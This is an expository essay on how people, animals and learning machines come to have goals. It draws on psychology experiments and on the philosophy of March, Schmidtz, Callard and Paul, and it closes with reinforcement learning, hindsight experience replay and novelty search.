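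Newer work casts doubt on the automatic link. In *An attempt to replicate action-effect learning and its generalization without stimulus-stimulus learning* (Ahrens, Liesefeld and colleagues, 2026), people pressed one key to produce a picture of a banana and another to produce a picture of a pig. Later they saw one of the pictures just before a signal to press a particular key. If seeing a picture prepared people to press the key that had produced it, they should have been faster when the signal was for that key. A first group of 30 was no faster, and a second group of 30 was 17 milliseconds slower, for reasons the researchers couldn't identify. Yet nearly everyone could say afterwards which key had produced which picture.

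In a third experiment, with 57 people, the expected advantage did appear, and it was 13 milliseconds. But during the learning phase a lit box had indicated which key to press, so each picture regularly followed a box as well as a press, and people may have linked the picture to the box. *The Case of Watson vs. James* argues that studies of this type don't support ideomotor theory at all.

People clearly learned what the keys did, whether or not the link is automatic, but nothing suggests that any of them came to want a tone or a picture of a pig. Like Dewey's infant when it connects crying with feeding, they knew what their action produced, but they had no need like the infant's hunger to give them a reason to use that knowledge.

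### Hommel's theory of goals

Hommel, one of the two designers of the tone experiment, tries to explain what goals are and where they come from in *GOALIATH* (2021). The name is a loose acronym for "GOALs guide Intentional Actions THrough criteria". He begins by warning that a goal may exist only in the mind of an observer. For example, a toy vehicle with a light sensor wired to its wheels can look as if it wants to reach a lamp. He thinks people have something more inside them, because they represent results in advance, notice when a result isn't the one they expected, and act differently in the same situation on different days. He defines a goal as whatever makes these three things possible.

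His theory has two parts. One is a store of "event files", each of which records a movement, what followed it, and perhaps how easy or pleasant it was. A child may first close a hand round a cup without meaning to. Afterwards the child has a file that links the movement to the feel and sight of grasping a cup, and can use it to grasp one on purpose.

The other part is a set of selection criteria, the features a result should have. A hungry person who also wants company has the criteria "reduces hunger" and "sociable". Each criterion activates every file that matches it, and the person acts on the most active file. Hommel gives no numbers, but suppose "reduces hunger" adds 0.6 to a file's activation and "sociable" adds 0.5. Cooking alone scores 0.6, going to the cinema with friends scores 0.5, and having friends round for dinner scores 1.1, so she invites her friends. Hommel thinks it makes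 little sense to ask which single goal she was pursuing, since several unrelated wants led to the dinner.

People pick up possible goals "on the fly", by acting and seeing what happens. This reverses the traditional view that babies are born with goals and lack only the bodily control to reach them. People also need criteria, or selectors, for choosing among possible goals. Hommel traces these to biological drives, needs acquired while growing up, and short-term aims such as following an experimenter's instructions. Hunger can be a selector without being a goal, so his theory fits the view that selectors come before goals.

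Hommel's theory also suggests how something a person has learned could itself become a selector. In the theory, any feature that is active enough can act as a criterion, whatever made it active. A child whose family constantly praises achievement may come to see achievement as part of who she is. Hommel suggests that because she is almost always aware of herself, achievement would almost always be active as a criterion. The guitarist might similarly come to think of herself as someone who plays, and judge a free evening by whether it gives her time to play. This would be one way for a motive to become independent of its origin, as Allport thought motives could.

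Hommel offers this as a possibility and doesn't test it. He admits that psychologists still don't know how commitment to a goal works, and points out that saying someone works hard because of a "need for achievement" mostly redescribes the hard work. The laboratory evidence for his event files is weaker than it looked in 2001. But experiments on animals support fairly well his claim that people have to learn through experience to connect even the feeling of hunger with food. He also thinks that someone who notices little of what goes on in her stomach may eat because the clock shows it is dinner time.

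### Making the outcome worthless

In an experiment published in 1981, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson tested whether rats press a lever in order to get food. The rats earned one kind of food by pressing and received another kind free. Adams and Dickinson then made some rats ill after they ate the earned food and others ill after they ate the free food. When the rats got the lever back, it no longer produced anything. The rats that had become ill after the earned food pressed it less than the others did.

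The last step matters most because the lever delivered no food during the test. If it had, the rats could have learned then that pressing now led to something nasty. Instead, they had to combine their knowledge of what the lever used to deliver with how much they now wanted it. A cat that learns only by Thorndike's law of effect couldn't do this, because making the food disgusting wouldn't weaken the connection that earlier satisfaction had strengthened.

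Most researchers now use a gentler version, which *Goal-Directed Behavior and Instrumental Devaluation* describes. A rat learns to press one lever for food pellets and another for sugar solution. The experimenter lets the rat have as much as it wants of one food, then gives it access to both levers, which no longer deliver anything. The rat typically presses the lever for the other food more. The second lever helps rule out general fullness or sleepiness, which would make the rat press both levers less. The result is fairly robust. In *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure*, three groups of rats with different drug histories all pressed less for the food they had just had their fill of, during a five-minute test in which neither lever delivered anything.

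*The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes a companion test that changes the connection between pressing and food without changing the food's value. The experimenter starts giving the food whether or not the animal presses, and the animal presses less. In the two-number version of Dewey's infant, this test lowers e, how likely the act is to bring food, and devaluation lowers v, how much the infant wants the food. Psychologists call an act goal-directed if it responds to both changes.

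Rats don't always stop pressing a lever for food that has since made them ill. In 1982 Adams reported that rats with much longer training kept pressing. Psychologists usually say that the pressing had become a habit. Hommel rejects the sharp division between habits and willed acts and thinks the same mechanism produces both, but he would still have to explain why the same change in the food changes some rats' behavior and not others'.

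Very young children also fail to adjust their actions when the value of an outcome changes. In 2008 Ulrike Klossek and her colleagues let children between one and four touch pictures on a screen to play short cartoons, and then showed them one of the cartoons until they tired of it. Afterwards, the older children touched the picture for that cartoon less than the other one, but children under about two touched both equally. In a 2009 study by Ben Kenward and his colleagues, toddlers learned to press a button to get an object out of a box, and the experimenters then made the object more attractive. Two-year-olds took its new value into account when they next had a chance to press, but younger toddlers did not.

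If eighteen-month-olds don't yet act for the sake of a result in this sense, it is doubtful that three-month-olds kick for the sake of the mobile. They may have only a tendency to kick that the mobile strengthens. But a toddler may know that she is bored with a cartoon and still find it hard to keep her finger off a picture she has touched many times. The studies suggest that children can reliably use the present value of a result from about the age of two, but they don't show that younger children have no goals.

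### A rat has to taste the food

Bernard Balleine and Dickinson found that an animal has to learn that food is better when it is hungry before hunger increases acts like pressing a lever for food. They called this incentive learning.

*Animal emotion* describes an experiment that Balleine published in 1992. Rats that were not hungry learned to press a lever for a food they had never eaten before, either protein pellets or a starchy solution. Balleine then made some of them hungry and let them press the lever, which no longer delivered food. The hungry rats pressed no more than the others, unless they had already eaten the new food while hungry, away from the lever.

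The same thing happens with thirst. *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* describes an experiment in which hungry rats learned to get pellets with one action and sugar solution with another. When the experimenters then made the rats thirsty, the animals favored the action for sugar solution only if they had already drunk it while thirsty. Unlike the conditioned reactions Pavlov studied, such as a dog's salivating at a signal for food, deliberate-looking acts don't change directly with the animal's bodily state.

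In the two-number model, suppose a rat that isn't hungry thinks a press has a 0.8 probability of bringing a pellet and values a pellet at 0.3. It then presses with probability 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. If hunger raised the value directly, the rat would press more as soon as it became hungry. In Balleine's experiment, the probability would stay at 0.24 until the rat had eaten a pellet while hungry. If it then valued a pellet at 0.9, the probability would rise to 0.72. These numbers are invented, but the experiments found this order of events.

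This is some of the best evidence that an agent can form a definite goal from a need. The hunger comes first and makes the food taste better. But the rat doesn't learn from hunger alone that this food is worth working for. It has to come across the food while hungry, which may happen by luck.

### Do people find their preferences or make them up?

In 1956 the American psychologist Jack Brehm tested whether adults come to like something more because they chose it. He asked women to rate household goods, such as a toaster and a desk lamp, and then let each woman choose one of two to keep. When the women rated the goods again, on average they rated the one they had chosen higher than before and the one they had turned down lower. Brehm argued that people feel uncomfortable about giving up something good, so they make the choice look better to themselves. His method became known as the free-choice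 experiment, and psychologists repeated the finding for fifty years.

In 2010 Keith Chen and Jane Risen showed that the design can produce this result even if nobody's liking changes. Izuma and Murayama stress in their 2013 review, *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, that many researchers kept using the old design without answering this criticism.

The problem is that ratings are imprecise. Imagine a hundred women who all rate the toaster and the lamp 5 out of 10. Half of them actually like the toaster slightly better, at 5.5 against 4.5, and half like the lamp better by the same amount, but small errors in their first ratings hide this. Each woman then picks the one she prefers. If the second ratings are accurate on average, the chosen article gets 5.5 and the rejected one 4.5. This one-point gap appears even though no woman's preference has changed, because the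 choices reveal preferences that the first ratings missed. Chen and Risen found a gap of this kind even among people who chose after both ratings, when their choice could not have affected either.

*When Flexibility Is Stable* describes two kinds of reply to Chen and Risen's criticism. In one, Sagarin and Skowronski argued that Chen and Risen had treated choices as a perfect guide to preferences. People who like two things about equally may choose between them almost at random. More random choices reveal less about preferences, which makes the false gap smaller. This limits the criticism, but it can't be used to defend a particular old experiment unless someone knows how random the choices in it were.

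The better reply was an experiment in which the choices couldn't reveal existing preferences. Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan told people that two holiday destinations would flash up too briefly to see and that they would choose between them unconsciously, but showed only dummy items. After each "choice", they told people which destination they had picked. *I Choose, Therefore I Like* reports that people then rated that destination higher than before, but not if they thought a computer had chosen it. Risen and Chen accepted this method as a valid way round their objection. So believing that they chose something can make people like it more.

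In a 2005 study of choice blindness, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons, but on some trials they used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead. According to *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, most of these swaps went unnoticed, and people readily explained why they had picked a face they had just rejected. Their explanations were about as certain, detailed and emotional as the ones they gave for their real choices.

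In *Magic on the Menu*, the same team tried the trick in a supermarket. Shoppers tasted two jams and said which they preferred. Each pot secretly held both jams, one at each end. The experimenter turned the preferred pot over before shoppers tasted from it again, so they got the other jam, and asked them to explain their preference.

These experiments show that people can invent reasons for a choice without knowing it. They may still have had a preference to begin with, since someone can like one face better and forget which it was. More surprisingly, the mistake can slightly change what they prefer. In a later study by Johansson and Hall's group, people who had accepted the wrong face were more likely to choose it when they saw the same pair again.

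But nobody in these studies had much at stake. A shopper may not notice that someone has switched her jam, but the guitarist would notice if a friend returned her guitar case with a violin in it. The people in Sharot's experiment were rating holidays, which most people already like. Choosing a holiday raised it above another, but the experiment didn't show that choosing can make people want something that doesn't interest them, such as counting blades of grass.

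### Wanting something after the need has gone

In most of these experiments, people and animals pursued a result they had first come across by chance only if they already had a reason to care about it. The rats were hungry, and the babies liked watching things move. Nobody had a reason to care about the tones, and people learned to make them without showing any wish to hear them. Sharot's holiday study comes closest to an exception, because believing they had chosen a holiday itself made people like it more, but they already liked it to some degree.

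It is harder to show that a goal can become independent of the need behind it, but one finding about rats comes close. *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* reports that rats that had learned to press a lever for food while hungry didn't press less when full until they had eaten the food in that state. Eating it away from the lever shouldn't weaken a mere habit of pressing. So for a while the full rats were pursuing the food as a goal, still valuing it as they had learned to when hungry.

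Allport's sailor may be in the same position. He remembers what the sea was worth to him when he was young and poor, and he hasn't been on a ship since. Showing that he still longs for it now that he has money would not be enough. He would have to go to sea again, find out what it is like for him now, and still want to go back.

The guitarist can run this test more easily. If she took up the guitar because she was restless, she could keep playing for a few weeks after the restlessness has gone. If her interest then faded, it had depended on what playing used to do for her. If it lasted, she would still have to rule out habit and the other benefits of playing, as the sailor would.

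## Can it be reasonable to take up a goal one does not yet value?

After her weekend with the borrowed guitar, the guitarist has to give it back or buy her own. So far she likes one or two sounds. She doesn't yet care about playing well, and she knows the first few months will be dull and hurt her fingers. Later she can find out whether her interest has outlasted her restlessness, but she has to decide now, when she has hardly any interest to test.

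It is hard to see what reason she could have for taking up the goal of playing well. If she already values playing well, she has a reason to practise but doesn't need to acquire the goal. If she doesn't value it, playing well gives her no reason to begin. She could begin for some other reason, such as making friends, but then playing would seem to be just a means to friendship. If this argument is sound, nobody takes up a final end for a reason. People simply find that they have acquired one.

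### March's case for foolishness

The American organisation theorist James March thought that people should sometimes act without waiting for a reason. In his 1971 essay "The Technology of Foolishness" he attacked three common assumptions about sensible action, which a teaching handout of the same name lists as society's "articles of faith". The first is that people start with goals and choose actions to achieve them. The second is that they must act consistently with their beliefs and their roles in society. The third is that they should decide by working out the probable effects of each option, rather than by intuition or tradition.

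March didn't want people to stop acting for good reasons altogether. Jacobs and Statler (2004), in *Towards a Technology of Foolishness*, quote his view that people and organisations need "ways of doing things for which they have no good reason", and he adds: "Not always. Not usually. But sometimes."

*Entrepreneurial logics for a technology of foolishness* (2005) explains March's argument that a rational choice takes two guesses, one about what will happen and one about what the person will want when it does. The guitarist can make a fair guess at whether a year of practice would get her through a simple piece, but she also has to guess whether she will care about playing it by then. If she consults only her present wants, she is assuming that they won't change. March thought this a poor assumption. In a 2013 interview with Dong and Workiewicz, he said that he and his colleagues had found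 people's preferences to be somewhat unstable, generally inconsistent and not very precise.

If what people do affects what they later want, they can sensibly choose some actions because of the wants those actions may produce. March pointed out that adults accept this about children when they make a child try things she doesn't want to do, expecting her to come to want some of them. He thought adults could treat themselves the same way. He even defended imitation, as a bet that copying another person's way of living has a good chance of leading to attractive goals.

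March made five proposals. The main one is to treat goals as hypotheses, acting on them partly to find out whether they are worth having. He also suggested acting on intuitions one can't justify, and being more patient with hypocrites, since a man who praises generosity and gives nothing may be trying out the idea of being generous. Finally, he proposed that people be more willing to forget what they used to want, and that they treat their experience as a theory they can revise. For example, the guitarist may remember her school recorder lessons as proof that she is unmusical, when perhaps she only disliked the recorder.

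In March's view, play makes this possible. He defined play as a deliberate, temporary relaxing of rules in order to explore other rules. Jacobs and Statler describe a strategy team at a European telephone company whose members, after a takeover, no longer knew what they should be doing. In February 2001 the team spent two days building models of the company and its surroundings from more than 3,000 toy construction pieces, and then tried out changes such as removing a competitor from the model. The team could explore a possible future for the company without having to defend it first. One workshop can't show whether people find better goals this way than by ordinary planning.

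In the interview with Dong and Workiewicz, March recommended small experiments but also warned that people tend to abandon whatever they fail at before they know much about it. How well someone does at an activity depends on both its potential and her skill. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the value of an evening to the guitarist is the activity's potential multiplied by her skill, which runs from 0 to 1. The guitar has a potential of 10 for her, but her skill is 0.1, so an evening of it is worth 1. Chess has a potential of only 5, but she has played since school and her skill is 0.6, so an evening of it is worth 3. If she goes by results, she will play chess, get better at it and prefer it even more. She will never discover that the guitar would be worth 6 to her at the same level of skill. March calls this a competency trap. It gives her a reason to persist with the guitar longer than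 her early results seem to justify, although, as he admits, people who persist with something bad lose more money.

None of this helps her decide which goals to try. A boy who shoves another child to hear him yelp is also experimenting with a goal. March gives her a reason to take up some goals before she values them, but she can try only a few of the thousands available, so she also needs a reason to choose the guitar.

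### Organisations that act first

Studies of organisations give some support to March's claim that action often comes before purpose. Starbuck (1983), in *Organizations as Action Generators*, argues that organisations act mostly from routine and then invent problems to justify what they do. A factory makes goods each day because it has machines, a budget and workers who arrive expecting to make them, not because someone has just noticed a problem. Organisations also advertise and hold annual picnics largely from routine. When members discuss what to do, they often agree on a remedy first and then work out a central problem for it to solve. Starbuck cites a 1972 study by Witte in which only four of 233 decision processes closely followed the textbook order of finding a problem, comparing possible actions and choosing one.

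That striking figure doesn't show that the other 229 decisions lacked a goal. People can make a decision in a muddled order and still pursue the same goal throughout. The factory's founders wanted to make goods, and the workers carry out that aim on Tuesday morning whether or not anyone thinks about it.

Starbuck's main case, the Swedish firm Facit, shows more clearly how an activity can take over. Facit made typewriters, office furniture and other products, but its top managers thought of it as a maker of mechanical calculators. In the 1960s they borrowed heavily to build new calculator factories and turned down electronic calculators that one of their own subsidiaries had designed. This worked very well for a while, and sales and profits more than doubled between 1962 and 1970. Then demand for mechanical calculators collapsed. The managers closed the typewriter and furniture factories to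 save the calculator factories. When a larger firm bought Facit, its new managers found that customers wanted at least three times as many typewriters as the company could make, and at least twice as much furniture. They turned the company round in less than a year.

The old managers protected calculators as if making them were the purpose of the company. They may only have misjudged the market, since they could learn little from their sales reports about people who were buying electronic machines. Either way, they didn't treat making calculators as a hypothesis. Starbuck thinks that people watching the results of their own actions readily accept whatever confirms their expectations. They take credit for good results and blame bad ones on chance, so bad results seldom lead them to change what they do.

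The guitarist could make the same mistake. After paying for a guitar, she may decide that she has always loved music. She can't check whether this is true by asking herself why she plays, since people in the choice-blindness experiments gave fluent reasons for choices they hadn't made. If she acts first, as March recommends, she also needs a way to tell whether she has discovered a goal or made up an excuse.

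### Kate chooses surgery

The American philosopher David Schmidtz thinks people can take up a final end for an ordinary reason, without being foolish. He adds a fourth kind of end to the familiar instrumental, constitutive and final ones. He calls it a maieutic end, and a person achieves it by coming to have other ends. The word comes from the Greek for midwifery, which Socrates compared to his teaching.

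Schmidtz's main example is Kate, a teenager who wants to do something with her life but doesn't know what. Her maieutic end is to settle on a career. She decides on surgery, goes to medical school, and comes to pursue surgery for its own sake. She had a reason to choose surgery, because choosing it gave her the career she was looking for, but this needn't be her reason for pursuing it. Schmidtz thinks a person's reasons for choosing an end can differ from her reasons for pursuing it. He therefore rejects the assumption behind the puzzle about the guitarist, that anyone who takes up a goal for the sake of something else must go on pursuing it as a means.

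A critic might reply that if Kate chose surgery in order to have a career, surgery remains her means to having one, however much she enjoys it. Schmidtz answers that his own love of writing helped him get a university job, and he may have known that it would when he began to develop the taste. It doesn't follow that he will stop wanting to write when he retires. He says that whether people's reasons change in this way is a question about psychology, which no definition can settle.

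The critic can also point out that Kate still values having a career. Schmidtz agrees, but he distinguishes valuing a thing from pursuing it. He always values his car, but he has to pursue it only if the brake fails and it starts to roll down a hill. Once Kate is a surgeon, she has a career and no longer pursues the goal of finding one. If surgery were only a means to prestige, she would lose her reason for it when she stopped caring about prestige. But choosing surgery achieves her goal of settling on a career, so she can continue it for its own sake after that goal has gone.

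Schmidtz sees a more general maieutic end behind Kate's wish for a career, which is to find things to live for. People can nearly always want more to live for, so this end may last all her life, and the critic can object that surgery may still be a means to it. Schmidtz replies with the example of Kate's marriage. She wanted someone to love, and in time she became devoted to her husband. If he were a means to having someone to live for, she should be ready to look for a replacement after his death. But she isn't, because she grieves for him and not for the loss of an outlet for her devotion.

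This is a good reply, though it works better for husbands than for careers. Some people change careers without regret, and they may have wanted only interesting work from the start. But Schmidtz's argument requires only that some careers become final ends, and that the people who chose them had a reason to.

His account better explains why Kate should choose a career at all than why she should choose surgery in particular. He thinks she can compare her options by asking which would suit her talents and which would challenge her without overwhelming her. If that doesn't settle it, she should pick one and hope to grow into it. People also choose means this way. A man who needs a car and can't find a clear best one will at some point do better to buy any good one than to keep looking.

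### Is there always an end left unjustified?

Kate wanted a career because she wanted something to live for. If she simply happens to want that, then her reasons still stop at an end that has no reason behind it, just as Hume thought they must. Schmidtz agrees that people start with ends they didn't choose, such as staying alive and being good at what they do. He accepts a version of the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt's point that nobody can ask what to care about without already caring about something. But he doesn't think the starting point has to remain unjustified. He tries to connect a person's ends in a circle, a possibility that Hume's argument left out. For Kate the circle would go like this:

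1. She operates on patients as part of being a surgeon, which she pursues for its own sake.
2. She chose surgery in order to settle on a career.
3. Settling on a career was part of finding something to live for.
4. Having something to live for strengthens her will to survive.
5. Staying alive lets her go on being a surgeon.

At first, only instinct made Kate want to survive. Now she also has a reason to, because she has work she cares about. Schmidtz compares the original instinct to a launching pad, which a rocket needs only at the start, rather than to foundations, which a building always needs. He says the circle isn't empty, because its links depend on facts about people. For example, it would break if having something to live for made no difference to anyone's will to live.

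The circle gives each of Kate's choices a reason, and Schmidtz thinks that leaves nothing more to justify. But it would work just as well for the man who counts blades of grass, if counting gave him something to live for, and for the man who lives to make others suffer. Schmidtz could accept this without contradiction, since he claims only that people can be rational in choosing a final end, not that the end itself is rational. He also admits that the argument doesn't work for someone who has no desire to live, unless another desire, such as a wish to avoid boredom, can take its place. So a person must start with some end she didn't choose, even if she later finds reasons for it.

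### Learning to hear the music

Kate had a gap in her life to fill, but someone who already has plenty to live for may also want to start caring about a particular new thing. The American philosopher Agnes Callard gives the example of a student who takes a music appreciation class because she wants to come to love classical music. For now it bores her, and she may have to promise herself chocolate to stay awake to the end of a symphony.

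In *Aspiration* (2018), Callard thinks that this student acts on an incomplete grasp of the music's value and knows it is incomplete. The student expects to understand later what she was really after. Her reason can't be only chocolate or a good grade, because then getting it would satisfy her. It can't be the value a music lover hears in the music either, because she can't hear that yet. Callard calls such reasons proleptic, meaning that they anticipate something the person doesn't fully have yet. She distinguishes aspiration from ambition, in which a person works hard for something whose value she thinks she already understands, such as wealth.

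On this account, the original puzzle rests on the mistake of treating valuing as all or nothing. The student values music a little, and badly, and is trying to value it better. Her reason also differs from Kate's. Law or engineering would have satisfied Kate's wish for a career, but the student would not be satisfied if the class left her with a love of chess. On Callard's view, the student also looks up to the music lover she may become and treats her own present taste as needing correction. This reverses the usual view, on which she would judge that later self by what she cares about now.

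This describes learning to like difficult music well. The weak point is that the student has to trust a judgment she can't yet make for herself. If the music has little value, she may still learn to love it through effort and repetition, and she will then approve of the result. Similarly, a young man who admires a cruel gang can feel that he doesn't yet see what its members see in cruelty, and can work at seeing it. So someone can feel that they grasp a value incompletely, and later feel sure of it, even if the value was never there. The student can reduce the risk by relying on people who also know other kinds of music, and by noticing whether she starts to hear differences she couldn't hear before. But hearing these differences shows only that they exist, and she still has to judge whether they are worth caring about.

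### Choosing what one can't imagine

L. A. Paul, another American philosopher, argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that in some choices the second of March's two guesses can't be made in the usual way, which is to imagine what each option would be like and choose the one you prefer. A person can't know what some experiences are like without having them. Paul's simple example is the taste of a durian, a strong-smelling fruit. She calls such an experience transformative if it also changes what the person cares about most, and her main example is having a first child.

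Standard decision theory tells people to multiply the value of each possible outcome of an act by its probability, add up the results, and choose the act with the highest total:

expected value = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + …

A woman deciding whether to have a child may know the probabilities fairly well. But according to Paul, she doesn't know the value of being a parent, as far as this depends on what being a parent is like for her. She can't work it out by imagining parenthood, because she has no relevant experience to draw on.

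The British philosopher Richard Pettigrew replied that people can treat an unknown value like any other unknown fact and assign probabilities to it. Suppose the guitarist thinks there is a 0.3 chance that playing well would be worth 10 to her and a 0.7 chance that she would give up, losing time and money worth 2. The expected value is 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 2 = 1.6, which is more than the 0 she gets by handing the guitar back. She can make this choice without knowing what playing well is like, as long as she has a rough idea of how often people like her end up glad they learned.

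Paul is wary of this kind of answer for major choices. A person who decides to have a child because of a survey of other parents has stopped asking what she wants from her own life. The survey may also be a poor guide to her case. The figure of 10 depends on whose preferences count, because it comes from the woman who will love playing, and the woman who has to choose isn't that person yet. Paul imagines someone whose friends have all become vampires. They say it is wonderful and that no human can understand why. The vampires may be sincere, but becoming vampires has changed what they like, so a human has reason to hesitate before treating their enthusiasm as advice. *Camping on Seesaws*, which advises people who redesign organisations, treats such a change as a practical matter. It recommends designing for the organisation that is coming into being, because the old one will be gone by the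 time the design is in place. That is sensible advice for organisations, but it doesn't settle whether a person should plan for a self whose wants she would now find strange.

Paul suggests that people can choose a transformative experience for the sake of discovery. They can ask whether they want to find out what that life is like and who they would become, without claiming to know whether they will enjoy it. Curiosity is a reason they can have before the experience, though not always a strong one. Few people would have a child mainly out of curiosity, and curiosity does not justify taking up cruelty.

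Callard objects that Paul makes too much of the moment of decision. People who want children usually spend years learning to care about what parents care about, by looking after nephews or picturing a family with a partner, and they keep learning after the birth. This is true of many parents, but it only partly answers Paul. March's advice to run small experiments works only if their results also hold at a larger scale. Someone may learn very little from a weekend with a nephew about raising her own child for twenty years, a commitment she can't reverse.

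### Advice for the guitarist

The guitarist can return her instrument, which makes her choice much easier. She can play for three months before deciding whether to take up the whole goal of playing well. By then she will know more about what playing is like and whether she is coming to care about it. The trial is reasonable even though she doesn't yet value playing well, because she would lose little by trying and the fact that she liked the sound is already some evidence in its favour.

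March would tell her to buy a cheap guitar and act for a while like someone who wants to play, without asking herself every evening whether she does. Above all, she shouldn't stop just because she is bad at it. Starbuck's work suggests she could also write down now what would persuade her to give up, because in three months she may have adjusted her memories to fit what she has done.

Schmidtz would want to know about the rest of her life. If she is restless because she has too little to live for, she has a good reason to take up something absorbing, though not necessarily the guitar. In his essay, Kate also plays jazz guitar for its own sake, but her friends find her playing intolerable, and he doubts it could give her the sense of competence she gets from surgery. He also considers someone who is gripped by the guitar without ever choosing it. He says her goal is still rational in a sense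 if taking it up gave her something to live for, even if she never thought of it that way.

Callard would treat her pleasure in the sound as a first, poor grasp of what good players care about, and would probably send her to a teacher who could help her hear more. Paul would say she can't know from one weekend what it is like to play well, and would ask whether she wants to find out.

They would disagree most if she practised for a year and still didn't care about playing. March would say she had tested a hypothesis and could drop it. Schmidtz would say her choice had failed, because she still needed something to live for. If she chose as Paul suggests, she got part of what she wanted, since she now knows what a year of playing is like. Her position is most awkward on Callard's view, because she can't easily tell whether the music had less value than she thought or whether she stopped before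 she could appreciate it.

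## How do learning machines come to have goals?

Researchers can start many copies of a learning machine from the same point, record everything each copy does, and delete a single lesson from one copy's memory to see what changes. They can't send the guitarist back to her first weekend to see whether she would have come to love playing without the restlessness. The people who train a machine also choose what counts as success for it, whereas we have to guess at the guitarist's selectors.

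### Learning from rewards

Engineers call the main form of machine trial and error reinforcement learning. It repeats a simple cycle:

1. The system receives a description of its situation and acts.
2. It receives a number, the reward.
3. A rule adjusts the system so that acts followed by more reward become more likely.

The designer usually fixes both the description and the reward in advance. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025) gives the example of a chess program. Its description of the board includes facts such as whether the king has already moved, and its reward is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. The paper adds that, according to recent theoretical work, rewards of this kind can't fully express every goal.

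A reward often comes long after the act that earned it. One method, Q-learning, deals with this by keeping an estimate of how much reward will follow each act in each situation. After every act it moves the estimate for that act towards

R + γ × (the best estimate in the new situation)

Here R is the reward just received, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

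Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program faces two doors. The left door gives a reward of 1 and ends the round. The right door gives no reward, but it leads to a lever that gives 10. All the program's estimates of future reward start at 0, γ is 0.9, and each update moves an estimate halfway towards its new target. On the first trip through the right door, the door's estimate stays at 0 because the lever's estimate is still 0, but pulling the lever raises the lever's estimate to 5. On the second trip, the door's estimate moves halfway towards 0.9 × 5, to 2.25. The left door's estimate can never rise above 1, so the program now ranks the right door higher, although that door has never itself given a reward.

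The reward is a selector here, since it makes some acts more likely than others, but it isn't necessarily the system's goal. This program keeps estimates of future reward, but in many systems the reward only changes the strength of connections in a network. The finished system may contain nothing that represents the reward, just as the rule that increased crying in Dewey's infant contained nothing about food. Engineers often stop the rewards once the system performs well enough, and it keeps acting as before.

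### When does a trained system have goals?

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, answers this question by comparing two programs. AlexNet sorts pictures into a thousand categories. During training it labelled a picture, received the correct label, and adjusted its connections to do better. Its answer to one picture had no effect on which picture came next. DQN learned to play Atari video games from the image on the screen and the score. Each move changed what appeared on the screen afterwards, and a move that scored nothing could be the only way to reach a position where points were available.

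Butlin thinks DQN has goals and AlexNet doesn't. AlexNet has a function, as a heart does, and can perform it well or badly. But he thinks a system has goals only if its outputs result from learning that was sensitive to what those outputs make possible later.

On this account, a language model that has learned only to predict the next word in human writing has no goals, because its predictions during training never affected what it had to predict next. Companies usually go on to train such models by reinforcement learning, which could give them goals. A system that has stopped learning keeps its goals, since its past training still explains what it does. But Butlin says that a program trained to copy DQN move for move, by being shown the correct move in each position, would have no goals, even though nobody could tell the two apart by watching them play. The distinction therefore doesn't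 help much in predicting what a system will do next.

Butlin's account of goals is easier to satisfy than the psychologists' test. He says he isn't describing what it is for a person to have a goal in mind, or how goal-directed behaviour differs from habit. The program with the two doors has goals in his sense but would fail the psychologists' test. Suppose someone disconnects the reward from the lever, puts the program straight into the lever room and lets it pull the lever without reward until its estimate for the lever falls close to 0. When the program returns to the two doors, its estimate for the right door is still 2.25, so it goes right. It behaves like the overtrained rats that kept pressing for food that had made them ill.

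Other programs would pass, including one Butlin describes called R-Max. It keeps a table of where each act leads and another of the reward in each situation, and it looks several steps ahead before it acts. If it had learned that the lever gave no reward, it would go left the next time it faced the doors. So although some reinforcement learning produces only strong tendencies, it can also produce behaviour that depends on an expected result and its current value.

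### Turning a miss into a success

In these examples the designer decides what counts as success. In 2017 Marcin Andrychowicz and his colleagues at OpenAI published hindsight experience replay, a method that seems to count whatever happened as success.

In one task, a simulated robot arm had to hit a puck so that it slid along a slippery table and stopped at a target. The reward showed only whether the puck had stopped close enough. An untrained arm almost never gets the puck to the target, so nearly every try gets the same failing mark and the system has little to learn from.

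The solution was to make the target part of the description that the system receives, and to store each miss a second time with a different target. Suppose the target is 80 centimetres away, and the arm hits the puck at 1 metre a second, so that it stops at 50 centimetres. The system stores this hit as a failure for a target at 80 centimetres and as a success for a target at 50 centimetres. A harder hit, at 1.4 metres a second, sends the puck to 98 centimetres, which is another miss and another stored success. The system now has two successes to learn from without having hit the target once. The distance a puck slides grows with the square of its speed. Once the system has learned this pattern from many tries, it can hit the puck at about 1.26 metres a second and reach 80 centimetres.

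This resembles what happened to the guitarist, who produced a sound she hadn't aimed at and then aimed at it, except that she kept the sound because she liked it. The program treats every place the puck stops the same way, and nothing makes it favour 50 centimetres over 98. It learns how to reach any target on the table, but someone else still has to give it one. The designers also decided that a target is a place (rather than, say, a spin or a noise), how near to it the puck has to stop, and which results to store as successes.

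Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley went further and dropped the target. In novelty search, which they introduced in 2008, a computer evolves small networks that steer simulated robots through a maze. It keeps the robots that finish somewhere new and makes altered copies of them. A robot's score is the average distance between its finishing point and the nearest points where others have finished. If the three nearest are 2, 3 and 4 steps away, for example, it scores 3. The more obvious approach, keeping the robots that finish nearest the exit, tends to fill the population with robots stuck in a dead end close to it. In the harder of the two mazes in Lehman and Stanley's 2011 article, novelty search found the exit in 39 of 40 runs, while selecting for closeness to the exit found it in 3.

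The search selected robots for novelty, but no robot was trying to do something new, because none had any record of where the others had been. The designers still had to choose what counted as different. They compared finishing points, but if they had compared the number of left turns, the search would have kept finding robots that made a new number of left turns. When they opened the maze's outer wall, the method did much worse, because a robot could always finish somewhere new by wandering off.

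### Thirty hours on an island

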